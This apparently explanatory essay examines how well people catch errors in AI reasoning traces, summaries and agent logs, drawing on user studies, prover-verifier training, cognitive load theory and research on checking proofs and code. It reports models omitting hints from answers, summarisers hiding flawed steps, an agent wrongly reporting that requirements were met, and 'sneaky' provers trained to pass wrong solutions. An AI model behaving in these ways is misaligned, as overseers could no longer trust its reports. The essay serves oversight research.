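- "The school earns £1,080 from tickets and makes £680 after costs." The error has gone from the text but not from the answer. The reader would have to work out the costs from scratch.
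- "After £250 for the hall and £135 for programmes, the school makes £680." The summariser has corrected the flawed step. A careful reader will see that the total is wrong, but will blame the final subtraction, which the model did correctly.

The reasoning model can also make a correction like this without stating it in the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases where a model makes an error in an intermediate step and later continues as if it had not. The mismatch remains in the raw trace, but a summary of the conclusion would omit it.

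Summaries may be especially likely to lose what a reviewer most needs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared people's summaries of documents with those of five models, and suggests that models revising their own summaries tend to drop content they judge uncertain. In a trace, a sentence like "I'm not sure this still holds after the correction" is a good place to start looking for errors. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) deals with models that silently override claims in the documents they summarise, and includes a category for models that reason towards a faithful summary and then write an unfaithful one.

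Models can routinely omit relevant information from the text they write for users. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models acknowledged hints placed in their questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b acknowledged them in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its answers. Two other models did so in about 98% of traces and 3% to 5% of answers. An answer is not quite a summary of the trace, but a reviewer who saw only the answers would almost never have learned about the hints.

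A summary can therefore make each error easier to see and still raise the miss rate. Let *q* be the share of flawed steps that survive in the summary, *s* the chance that a reviewer catches a surviving one, and *t* the chance that they detect the error when the flawed step has gone, for instance by redoing the calculation. Then

miss rate = 1 − (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*t*).

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors in the raw trace. With a summary, they catch 80% of the errors it preserves and 10% of those it omits. The summary then lowers the miss rate only if it preserves more than 57% of the errors. If it preserves 40%, reviewers miss 62% of errors, up from 50%, even though they find the work much more pleasant.

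### Do people miss more errors with summaries?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the test missing from their research group's earlier study. They showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates who had studied the subjects but probably could not solve the problems. Each judged four right and four wrong answers, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

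| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Raw trace | 54.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% |

The miss rate was only 3 points lower with summaries than with the raw trace, and with about 100 judgments behind each figure, the true difference could be more than 10 points in either direction. People raised fewer false alarms with the raw trace, so if anything they were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones with it. Sensitivity (d′) was very low in all three conditions, at about 0.57 with the raw trace, 0.39 with the summary and 0.16 with the answer alone.

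Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and summaries can hinder people from detecting wrong answers, and that only arguments for and against the answer really helped them tell right from wrong. The figures do not support this well. People accepted 54% of wrong answers whether they saw the raw trace or no explanation, and their overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the raw trace or the two-sided arguments. They did accept the smallest share of wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, which is a good reason to retest those with more people.

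One explanation from cognitive load theory is that the problems were too hard for summaries to make a difference. If so, summaries should still help with moderately difficult problems. The researchers had asked people beforehand how well they knew each problem. On problems that people said they might be able to solve given more time, they were right 62% of the time with the raw trace and 52% with the summary. The samples were small, but this difference is the opposite of what the theory would suggest.

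People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. They accepted 77% of answers when they found the summary helpful and 25% when they did not, but their accuracy was almost the same (57% and 58%). With raw traces, they were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (67%) than when they found it helpful (56%). This does not show that unhelpful traces are better, because people gave their ratings after judging the answer and may have called a trace unhelpful because they had just rejected its conclusion.

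### Summaries of what an agent did

An AI *agent* carries out tasks, for example by browsing the web, so its trace records actions as well as reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check these traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used an existing display that listed every action with short summaries in between. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

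The researchers then designed three kinds of summary. People caught 9 of 23 wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 12 of 23 with a paragraph that linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between designs, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong results often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right page and looked for the right thing without showing that it misread what it found.

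In the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record, so that people could click from a requirement to the relevant action. Accuracy was 77% with this version and 73% with the record alone. We reconstructed the underlying counts from the reported averages. People missed 11 of 24 wrong results in both versions, and the improvement came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

People who found an error did so faster with the new version, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who missed one were more confident that the result was right, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this misplaced confidence. The checklist relied on the agent's account of what it had done, so it showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

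*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and performance among 36 people supervising a coding agent. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied a lot. Many ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect.

### Training a model to write for its checkers

A developer can also train the model itself to write checkable solutions, which avoids the risk that a separate summariser will omit the flawed step. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check under time pressure.

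They then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger one, the prover, earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers repeated this for several rounds, so the verifier had to learn to detect increasingly subtle errors. They hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

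As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the solutions had become easier to check. But helpful solutions are mostly right and successful sneaky ones are always wrong, so we would see the same pattern if the model had become more persuasive and people accepted more of everything. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often people caught ordinary errors in the helpful model's work. The model that produced the clearer solutions also got fewer problems right than one trained only for correctness.

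### Why layout changes seemed to work better

Zhou and colleagues found that a graph and other interactive formats helped students locate flawed steps, while none of these rewrites clearly reduced misses. But the colour experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which came closest to changing layout alone, increased misses. The studies also differed in several other ways, so the results don't establish that layout changes work and rewriting does not.

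| Study | What changed | Same flawed steps in each version? | Share of items that were wrong | Effect on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Layout, plus a list of key quantities | Yes | 90% | Fewer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Colour only | Yes | 50% | More |
| Lim and colleagues | Wording | No, planted separately | About half | Hardly any |
| Schröppel | Wording, length and layout | No, the model's own errors | 50% | Probably more |
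| Palod and colleagues | Summary in place of trace | Perhaps not, as the summary could omit them | 50% | No clear difference |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (last study) | Linked checklist added to the record | Yes | 50% | None |

The share of wrong items may matter more than it seems. When half the items are sound, which was not the case in Zhou's experiment, a tidy presentation can encourage people to stop looking for errors, so the same graph might help less in ordinary work.

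The list of quantities in Zhou's experiment also differed from the summaries described here because it summarised the question and left the reasoning intact. A reader could compare each step with the list, and no flawed step could disappear. Summaries of the reasoning can omit a flawed step because they shorten the text that the reviewer is supposed to check.

The versions that researchers called "plain" also differed between studies. Lim and colleagues showed every format, including ordinary chain of thought, as separate steps. Their readers named the flawed step in 88% of plain traces, about as often as Zhou's students did with the graph (85%) and far more often than those students did with plain text (66%). Seeing each problem six times must have helped, but separating the steps may have provided most of the benefit that structure can offer on a short solution, leaving little for a plan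 to add.

Researchers could use Schröppel's materials to separate the effects of the interactive display and the self-contained steps fairly cleanly. They could put the standard text into his display and print the self-contained steps as ordinary paragraphs, with the same errors planted in every version. If the display helps reviewers and the repeated premises hurt them, his original comparison would have combined two opposing effects.

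## Why structure may help novices and hinder experts

Most people in the experiments on layout and rewriting were students or members of the public, but difficult traces often go to specialists, such as the physicists who annotated solutions for Yeadon and colleagues. Better organisation might help these reviewers less, and educational psychologists have found that it can hinder people who know a subject well. Their studies looked at people who were learning or reading for understanding, and none measured whether anyone missed an error in a text.

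### How knowledge lowers the load

Because schemas combine details into single items, the same trace has a lower intrinsic load for an expert than for a beginner. To check the inference in step 7 of the school play problem, a beginner has to hold three items: the model multiplied by 300, the 300 was meant to be the number of tickets, and step 5 had changed that number to 270. An accountant might see these as a single item, an out-of-date ticket count. Searching for premises adds three more items, so the accountant would hold four in total instead of the beginner's six. The untidy text that overloads a beginner would therefore just fit into the accountant's working memory.

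Adding links would lower the accountant's total from four to one. But according to the theory, this should not help the accountant catch more errors, because the raw trace already fit in working memory.

This assumes that the accountant still recognises the pattern when the text is badly organised. Chess experts are very good at remembering positions from real games, and schemas are a popular explanation. But the meta-analysis *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* reports that they keep some advantage over novices even when the pieces are shuffled. Large schemas cannot explain this advantage, because a shuffled board contains no large patterns. A disorganised trace is far from random, but if it scatters the ticket count over 200 sentences, the accountant may have to rely on smaller pieces of knowledge. Experts should therefore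 cope better than novices with a disorganised trace, but perhaps not as well as with an organised one.

### An experiment with wiring diagrams

Psychologists call it *expertise reversal* when guidance that helps novices stops helping people who know the subject, or harms them. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller reviewed the evidence in 2003, and Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007) collected results from many more experiments.

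In one of these, published in 1998, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught trainees to understand electrical wiring diagrams. One version had written explanations inside the diagram, and the other had the diagram alone. They tested the trainees as novices, gave them all the same intensive training and tested them again, then repeated this with further training. The tasks became more complex as the trainees improved.

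The novices learned more from the version with explanations. After training, that advantage shrank as the diagram alone became more effective. After further training, trainees learned more from the diagram alone and rated it as easier. The table gives effect sizes, the differences between average scores measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour the version with explanations.

| Test | Novices | After intensive training |
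|---|---|---|
| Operation and troubleshooting | +1.67 | −0.44 |
| Fault-finding | +1.89 | −0.88 |

These figures come from only 17 people at the novice stage and 30 at the later one. If equal numbers saw each version, the true effect on trained people could be anywhere from about −1.2 to +0.3 on the first test and from −1.6 to −0.1 on the second. The explanations clearly became less useful as people learned, but the evidence that they became harmful is weaker.

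The trainees took the fault-finding test after studying the diagrams, so it measured what they had learned from the diagrams. It did not measure whether they could spot mistakes in the diagrams, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

Kalyuga explains the reversal as a kind of redundancy. Trained people already knew what was in the explanations, but still had to read them and match them to their own knowledge. He also cites Mayer's suggestion that a presented explanation may conflict with the one an expert would normally use. Reconciling the two also takes working memory.

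### Definitions, outlines and overviews

Putting explanations inside a diagram is quite different from reorganising a reasoning trace, but several other experiments in Kalyuga's review changed how a text or lecture was organised.

| Version with more structure | Compared with | Effect on novices | Effect on experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions placed above difficult words | Glossary at the end | +0.30 | −0.53 |
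| Outline of a lecture | List of terms | +0.29 | −1.05 |
| Hierarchical map of linked pages | Map showing a network of topics | +0.84 | −0.73 |
| Text with an interactive overview | Text without one | +1.17 | +0.38 |

Yeung and others (1998) compared definitions printed next to the words in a text with a glossary at the end, which they expected to split readers' attention. Fifth-grade pupils did understand more with the definitions next to the words, but university students understood more with the glossary, probably because readers who know a word can ignore its glossary entry but can hardly avoid a definition printed next to it. These definitions are the closest comparison to notes beside the steps of a trace. Notes that open only when a reviewer clicks on a step might therefore suit a mixed group of novices and experts better than notes that are always visible.

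The interactive overview helped both groups, so structure does not always hinder people who know the subject. Whether it does may depend on how much of that structure they already know. An expert may know every term in a lecture but not know how a particular author has arranged a text.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies of expertise reversal, with almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that more support had an effect of +0.505 for learners with little prior knowledge and −0.428 for those with a lot. If scores followed a bell curve, the average low-knowledge learner with more support would outscore about 69% of similar learners with less, while the average high-knowledge learner with less support would outscore about 67% of those with more.

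These effects are large enough to matter, but the one for novices is less than a third the size of the one in the wiring-diagram experiment. They were largest in higher education and smaller in language and the humanities. The results are hard to apply to a particular reviewer. Learning & the Brain points out that prior knowledge and support both vary continuously, so no exact point separates novices from experts. "Support" in this field also includes whole teaching methods, such as worked examples. A worked example differs from an unsolved problem far more than one layout of a trace differs from another.

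### Can gaps in a text help people who know the subject?

Other researchers reached a similar result by studying *coherence*, which is how easily a reader can connect a text's sentences to each other and to its overall theme. In 1996 Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Songer and Walter Kintsch gave students more and less coherent versions of a science text. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) describes the kind of editing researchers did in this and similar experiments. They replaced pronouns with nouns, linked new concepts to familiar ones, and added headings and sentences that related each paragraph to the topic.

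All the students did better with the coherent version on questions about what the text stated. On questions that required inference or problem solving, students who knew little about the subject still did better with the coherent version, but those who knew more did better with the least coherent one.

McNamara's explanation was that gaps in a text make knowledgeable readers use what they know to connect sentences, which helps them understand the subject. Readers without that knowledge cannot fill the gaps. Kalyuga suggests instead that the added explanations were redundant for knowledgeable readers and took up working memory. Experts in the wiring and glossary experiments reported a lower load with the sparser versions, which fits Kalyuga's explanation better. But those experiments used different materials, and both explanations could be partly true.

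If gaps help only by making people think, they should do little for reviewers, who are already looking for errors. But if the extra text is a burden, it could burden even an alert reviewer.

The pattern has been hard to reproduce. Long and colleagues list three different results that this series of experiments found on questions that need deeper understanding. Sometimes coherence made no difference. Sometimes knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text, while other readers were unaffected. Only some results showed knowledgeable readers doing better with the less coherent text and the others doing better with the more coherent one.

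The effect of structure may also depend on reading skill. In 2007 Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara gave 143 college students either a more cohesive text, which made the connections between ideas more explicit, or a less cohesive one. Among students who knew the subject, the less skilled readers did better with the less cohesive text, while the skilled readers did better with the more cohesive one. Perhaps skilled readers think about the connections without needing gaps to prompt them. Many expert reviewers are probably skilled readers too, which is a reason to expect organised text to help them. The 2007 result also appeared on questions about what the text stated. In the 1996 experiment, everyone had done better on such questions with the coherent version.

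In a larger study, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020), 511 high-school students took a reading assessment about either ecosystems or women's suffrage. On ecosystems, students scored 46.1% with the more cohesive version and 45.3% with the less cohesive one. On women's suffrage, they scored 33.9% with the more cohesive version and 34.4% with the less cohesive one, though cohesion had a small positive effect after adjustment for reading skill and prior knowledge. But the effect of cohesion did not depend on how much students already knew about the topic in either case.

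McCarthy and colleagues, including McNamara and O'Reilly, report failing to replicate the earlier findings. They suggest that their edits may not have affected the sentences needed to answer the questions, and that the guidance built into the assessment may have made up for the gaps. The students averaged only about 52% to 67% on the knowledge tests, so few can have been experts. The study is therefore better evidence against a strong effect among ordinary students than among specialists.

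These experiments also used texts whose claims were meant to be true, whereas an editor who makes a flawed trace more coherent has to state a false connection explicitly. Step 7 of the school play example might become "The school prints a programme for each of the 300 tickets it sells." This would make the error easier to find for a reviewer who remembers that the school sells only 270 tickets, but a reviewer who has forgotten might find the sentence convincing.

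### Three predictions for expert reviewers

Cognitive load theory can support at least three predictions about what happens when an expert reviews an organised trace.

| Prediction | Reason | What an experiment would find |
|---|---|---|
| No change in misses | Even the disorganised trace fits into the expert's working memory | The same miss rate, perhaps in less time |
| More misses | The structure repeats or conflicts with what the expert knows | A higher miss rate and more reported effort, especially when the expert would have solved the problem differently |
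| Fewer misses | The trace is too long or tangled even for an expert | A lower miss rate, mainly for steps whose premises are far away or have changed |

To avoid the after-the-fact explanations that de Jong criticised, researchers should decide beforehand which reviewers and traces each prediction applies to.

On short traces about familiar material, the sum of intrinsic and extraneous load (I + E) should be below an expert's capacity, so the theory predicts that structure will make no difference. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues doesn't fit this prediction well, because interactive formats helped undergraduates, who ought to count as experts on children's arithmetic. Even if the undergraduates missed errors through carelessness and not overload, the result is evidence that structure can help people who know the material.

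If experts have spare capacity, they should be able to read some unnecessary headings without being overloaded, which weakens the prediction that structure will harm them. Suppose an expert can hold four elements and the trace requires two. Headings that add a third would still fit. The addition could matter for a student, who would have one element of capacity left for learning instead of two. A reviewer doesn't need spare capacity for learning, so redundant text might slow an expert reviewer down without causing any misses.

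Structure is more likely to hinder experts if it conflicts with how they think. To count the ways to seat eight people round a table with three of them together, many people who know the topic would treat the three as a block. There are 5! = 120 ways to arrange the block and the other five people, and 3! = 6 ways to arrange the three within it, which gives 720. A model might instead start with all 5,040 arrangements and subtract the 4,320 in which the three are not all together. A heading such as "Count the unwanted arrangements" would help a reviewer follow this method, but a layout that forced the reasoning into the block method would make the actual steps harder to check.

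Structure may also help experts when the material is very demanding. Kalyuga describes a 2006 experiment in which middle-school students used a simulation of how gases behave. One version showed temperature, pressure and volume as words and numbers, and the other added pictures, such as burners for temperature. When students had to consider two quantities, the pictures helped those with little knowledge (+1.60) and harmed those with more (−1.39). When they had to consider all three, the pictures helped both groups. The more knowledgeable students apparently needed support once the task became complex enough. But they were schoolchildren, and we can't tell from this experiment how long a reasoning trace must be to overload a professional.

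Experts may also benefit from structure because a trace can use names that their expertise doesn't help them interpret. Long and colleagues wrote less cohesive summaries of *Star Trek* episodes in which the same character might be called "Geordi", "LaForge" or "the chief engineer", without saying that these were the same person. A fan would already know that. A trace can similarly call one quantity "the total", "the earlier value" and "N", but the model may have invented these names for this one problem. An accountant who knows how ticket sales relate to income may still not know whether "the earlier value" means 300 or 270.

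An expert often doesn't need the subject explained but still needs to know how the trace fits together. Notes explaining why a rule works are therefore likely to be redundant for experts, while links to the latest value of a quantity could help them almost as much as novices. Researchers could test this by adding each kind of note to the same flawed traces.

### When an expert counts as a novice

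In this field, expertise means knowing how to do a particular kind of task. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* distinguishes this from "genuine high-level professional expertise". Kalyuga notes that by this definition even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. A distinguished professor can also be a novice at an unfamiliar kind of task.

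An expert reviewing a trace outside their specialty may need the same definitions and links as a student. Someone who studies prime numbers, for example, may have few useful schemas for a proof about the shapes of surfaces. Their general experience of proofs should still help, but not in identifying which premises a step in that field normally requires.

A reviewer can also know the subject but not the model's method. Someone who solves the seating problem using a block knows the answer should be 720 and can reject a trace that ends in 480. But that schema is much less useful for finding the flawed step in a calculation that uses subtraction, so a reviewer who is an expert at judging the answer may still be a novice at locating the error.

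Familiar knowledge can even get in the way. Kalyuga suggests that people tend to use whatever knowledge requires the least effort, which sometimes leads them to apply a familiar but wrong idea. A reviewer might assume the model is using the block method because its first few steps look similar, then reject a sound step that makes sense only under the other method, or pass a flawed step that would have been right under the block method. A sentence at the start naming the model's method might prevent both mistakes, even when the reviewer understands every calculation that follows.

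Job titles and years of experience are therefore poor ways to sort reviewers in an experiment. It would be better to have each reviewer first solve a similar problem by the method the trace uses. Kalyuga describes skipping intermediate steps as a typical sign of task-specific expertise, so researchers could record how fluently reviewers solve the problem as well as whether they get it right. They could then test whether the benefit of structure shrinks as fluency increases, without deciding in advance who counts as an expert.

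## Professionals checking long proofs, programs and manuscripts

Researchers have studied how well mathematicians, programmers and peer reviewers check long proofs, programs and manuscripts. People wrote this material, so the results may not carry over to reasoning traces. But many of the reviewers were specialists, unlike most participants in the experiments on traces.

### How mathematicians read a proof

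Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged six short proofs with no time limit. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes, and the other three were debatable.

| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it | Students who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
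| Three with clear mistakes (combined) | 0 of 36 | 28 of 54 |
| One that earlier researchers had judged sound | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| One with a missing reason | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| One about an integral | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

The students accepted the flawed proofs 52% of the time and the one proof that earlier researchers had judged sound 61% of the time, so they could barely tell them apart. The mathematicians rejected all three flawed proofs. Eight other mathematicians had already rejected almost identical versions in Weber (2008), *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* Across the two studies, 20 mathematicians made 60 judgments of flawed proofs without a miss. A better layout could not have improved on that, but the test wasn't hard, because the proofs had nine lines at most and one of them assumed what it was supposed to prove.

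Two mathematicians' remarks suggest that untidy writing can make experts reject sound reasoning, even when it doesn't make them miss errors. Five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians rejected the proof that earlier researchers had judged sound. One of them complained that the writer had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them "all in the right order". Only one of Weber's eight rejected the same proof, and the reason was its awkward opening.

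The mathematicians did not take significantly longer than the students. They spent 45% of their time on formulae, compared with 55% for the students, and more on the words, which carry most of the logic. Their eyes also moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines.

Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for unstated reasons why one line follows from another. In the longest proof, the mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more than the students did, especially where the reader had to supply such a reason. However, six of the eight pairs of neighbouring lines required the reader to supply a reason, so part of this difference may only reflect that the mathematicians' eyes moved more overall.

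Working out an unstated reason is intrinsic load, and a layout that gathers distant premises would not spare the reader that work. Such a layout might still help with a proof that runs over many pages, but these proofs each fitted on one screen.

Another option is to write the reasons into the proof. Inglis and Alcock did not test this, but they suggest that readers would then only have to judge whether each reason is correct. They also warn that too many explanations could make readers less engaged or distract stronger students, as in expertise reversal.

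Weber asked his mathematicians to think aloud so he could count how they judged each statement. Of 225 statements, they accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, constructing a proof in only 15 cases and relying on informal arguments in 33 and examples in 19.

One mathematician tested a claim about a number n by trying n = 8, although the proof had already assumed that n leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The claim was also true for 8, so the mathematician may have seen that the assumption made no difference. Or they may have forgotten the assumption, which a note beside the line could have prevented.

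Harder proofs led to more indecision. Only four of the eight mathematicians called a sound, published proof about perfect numbers valid. The others could not decide whether one step followed, and if Weber had made them choose, some would probably have wrongly rejected the proof. None of the mathematicians did research in number theory. One, a specialist in analysis, said they had to check every step in number theory because they didn't trust their intuition there. Another said that in an unfamiliar field they would probably just believe a printed proof.

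Mathematicians do not always describe their own reading accurately. Several of Weber's participants said they read through a proof for the big picture before checking the details. But Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians, on average, first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. One said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* also reports no evidence of skimming in research-level papers. Experts who ask for an overview may therefore not use it as they expect.

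### When a gap counts as an error

The proof with a missing reason went from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3" without mentioning primes. That step is valid because 3 is prime. It would fail for 4, since 6 × 6 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. All eight of Weber's mathematicians knew how to fill the gap, but five rejected the proof, two accepted it and one would not decide without knowing what the student had been taught.

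Larger studies have also found disagreement. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Those who accepted it usually did not change their minds when they heard an objection other mathematicians had raised, which suggests that many had not simply overlooked a problem.

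Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs than about computer-assisted or purely visual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one, but over 98% agreed about each of the other three, accepting two typical textbook proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples.

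Researchers who want to measure misses should therefore plant false statements rather than gaps. An expert who sees a gap and knows how to fill it may pass the proof, and counting this as a miss would confuse leniency with inattention. Such leniency may also partly explain why Yeadon and colleagues' annotators so often disagreed about which step in a physics solution was the first flawed one.

### Proofs written in levels

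A traditional proof runs from the assumptions to the conclusion, and readers often have to work out the overall plan for themselves. In 1983 Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels, with the plan at the top and the details underneath. One of his examples was a proof that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. Here is a shortened version:

> **Level 1.** Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. We will construct a number M that (a) none of them divides but that (b) has a prime factor of this kind, which is a contradiction.
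>
> **Level 2.** Let M be 3 plus 4 times the product of all the primes on the list except 3.
> (a) Dividing M by any prime on the list except 3 leaves a remainder of 3. 3 does not divide M either, because it does not divide M − 3.
> (b) M is odd and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. If all its prime factors left a remainder of 1, then so would M, by Level 3.
>
> **Level 3.** If two numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so does their product, because (4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1. The same is therefore true of any number of them.

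If the list were just 3, 7 and 11, M would be 4 × 7 × 11 + 3 = 311, which is another prime of the same kind. Leron also put a passage between the first two levels to explain why M has this form.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed a stricter method for checking algorithms, in which each numbered step has its own proof nested beneath it. In *How to Write a Proof*, he says that when he wrote long proofs in other ways, he got "lost in a maze of details" and couldn't keep track of what he had proved. In terms of cognitive load theory, the numbering puts that information on the page so that the writer doesn't have to hold it in working memory.

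One of the flawed proofs that the mathematicians rejected shows how this could expose an error. Its writer tried to prove the same result for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and relied on the false claim that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Someone using Lamport's method would have to write a proof under that line, and would probably discover that there isn't one. Having to supply the proof would help the writer, but might not help a reviewer who received the finished text. If the writer produced a convincing but wrong proof of the claim, the reviewer would have more to read and perhaps more reason to trust it.

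### What Lamport's experience can show

In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), Lamport says his method of writing structured proofs makes it harder to prove things that are not true. His testimony is relevant because he has used the method for twenty years and written many difficult proofs. But he knew which method he was using, and he had no comparison group of equally careful people writing the same proofs in the traditional way. His recommendation is also largely for authors. Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* reports his advice to write a structured proof to make sure the argument is watertight, even if a journal will print only a traditional one.

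Lamport also argues that traditional proofs often contain errors. In *Making Math More Rigorous* (2022), he writes that there is evidence of significant errors in about a third of all published, refereed mathematics papers. The figure comes from a small sample, described in *Errors in Proofs*. He looked at 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written of published papers, and judged that 17 of the papers contained an incorrect statement that the author had believed.

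Lamport classified the reviews again about 25 years later and got consistent results. He acknowledges that the figures rest on a subjective judgment about what authors believed, and invites others to classify the reviews independently. Bergman's papers were not a random sample of mathematics, so "a third of all papers" is a guess. Bergman's reviews show that a careful reader can find errors that a journal's referees missed. They are not evidence that structure would have helped those referees, because there was no comparison with papers in the structured style.

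### Do levels help readers?

In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested Leron's format on students. They first interviewed 18 mathematics students who had read at least one structured proof. Some liked having a summary at the top, but 14 complained that the proof jumped around. One drew arrows between the levels and said, "by the time I got down here I forgot what 2c was". Leron's format shows the plan clearly but separates each claim from its proof, which should make the proof harder to follow because of the split-attention effect.

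In the main experiment, 300 advanced students from 50 leading American mathematics departments each read one of two proofs online, in either the ordinary or the structured format. One proof was the proof about primes, and the other used calculus to show that an equation has no solution except zero. The students then answered questions without looking back at the proof.

| Question | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, structured | Primes, ordinary | Primes, structured |
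|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which summary is better? | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| How would the method adapt to a new problem? | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| How does the proof justify or use a claim? | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| How does the proof apply to a diagram or example? | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two differences were statistically significant. Readers of the structured calculus proof were better at recognising a good summary, and readers of the structured proof about primes were worse at applying the proof to an example. With this many questions, one significant difference could easily arise by chance. Structure did not help with the questions about justification, which are probably the closest to what a reviewer does. It also made almost no difference to how well students thought they had understood the proofs.

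Fuller and colleagues suspect that a summary helps mainly when readers already know the method. The calculus proof used familiar techniques, while many students had rarely seen anything like the proof about primes. One student said he could follow the calculus proof despite its format because he "already knew where it was going". If this is right, experts who know the method might benefit more than students from a plan at the top of a proof. But the format was new to the students, and practice with it might have helped them too.

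Showing readers how the steps connect has not clearly helped either. Fuller and colleagues describe an experiment with *e-proofs*, in which a computer highlighted the logical connections and gave explanations on request. Students who used an e-proof did no better on tests than students who read the same proof as ordinary text, and did worse than students who saw it in a lecture.

These experiments measured understanding and did not ask anyone to find an error. The two tasks may be similar, since *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences in how people read when they were checking a proof and when they were trying to understand it. But people whose eyes follow the same path can still notice different things, and a student who can choose the best summary of a proof may overlook a false line in it. It is still unknown whether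 writing a proof in levels reduces missed errors, and Fuller and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that it does.

### Code review and defects that span several places

Programmers routinely check each other's changes to a program before adding them, a practice called *code review*. As in a trace, a line can look correct on its own but be wrong because of something elsewhere. Suppose a programmer changes one file so that it gives prices in pence, while another file still treats them as pounds. A reviewer has to compare the two files to find the error. Researchers call this kind of error a *delocalised* defect.

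*Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 people, mostly professional developers. Each reviewed one small change and two larger ones to an open-source program. The researchers planted extra defects in the code and measured each participant's working memory capacity.

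People with more working memory found more of the delocalised defects. The association was moderate, and other factors influenced it. There was almost no association for other types of defect. Cognitive load theory predicts this pattern, which is some of the best support for the theory's account of checking. But the finding is a correlation, and people with more working memory may also differ in other ways that help them find such defects. It also doesn't show that a better layout would help people find more of them.

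In the same experiment, Baum and colleagues also tested their theory that reviewers work more efficiently when they see the parts of a code change in a good order, with related parts close together. They gave people the same code in different orders but could not reliably conclude whether order affected efficiency. Order may still matter, but reviewers cannot yet count on it to save time or reduce misses.

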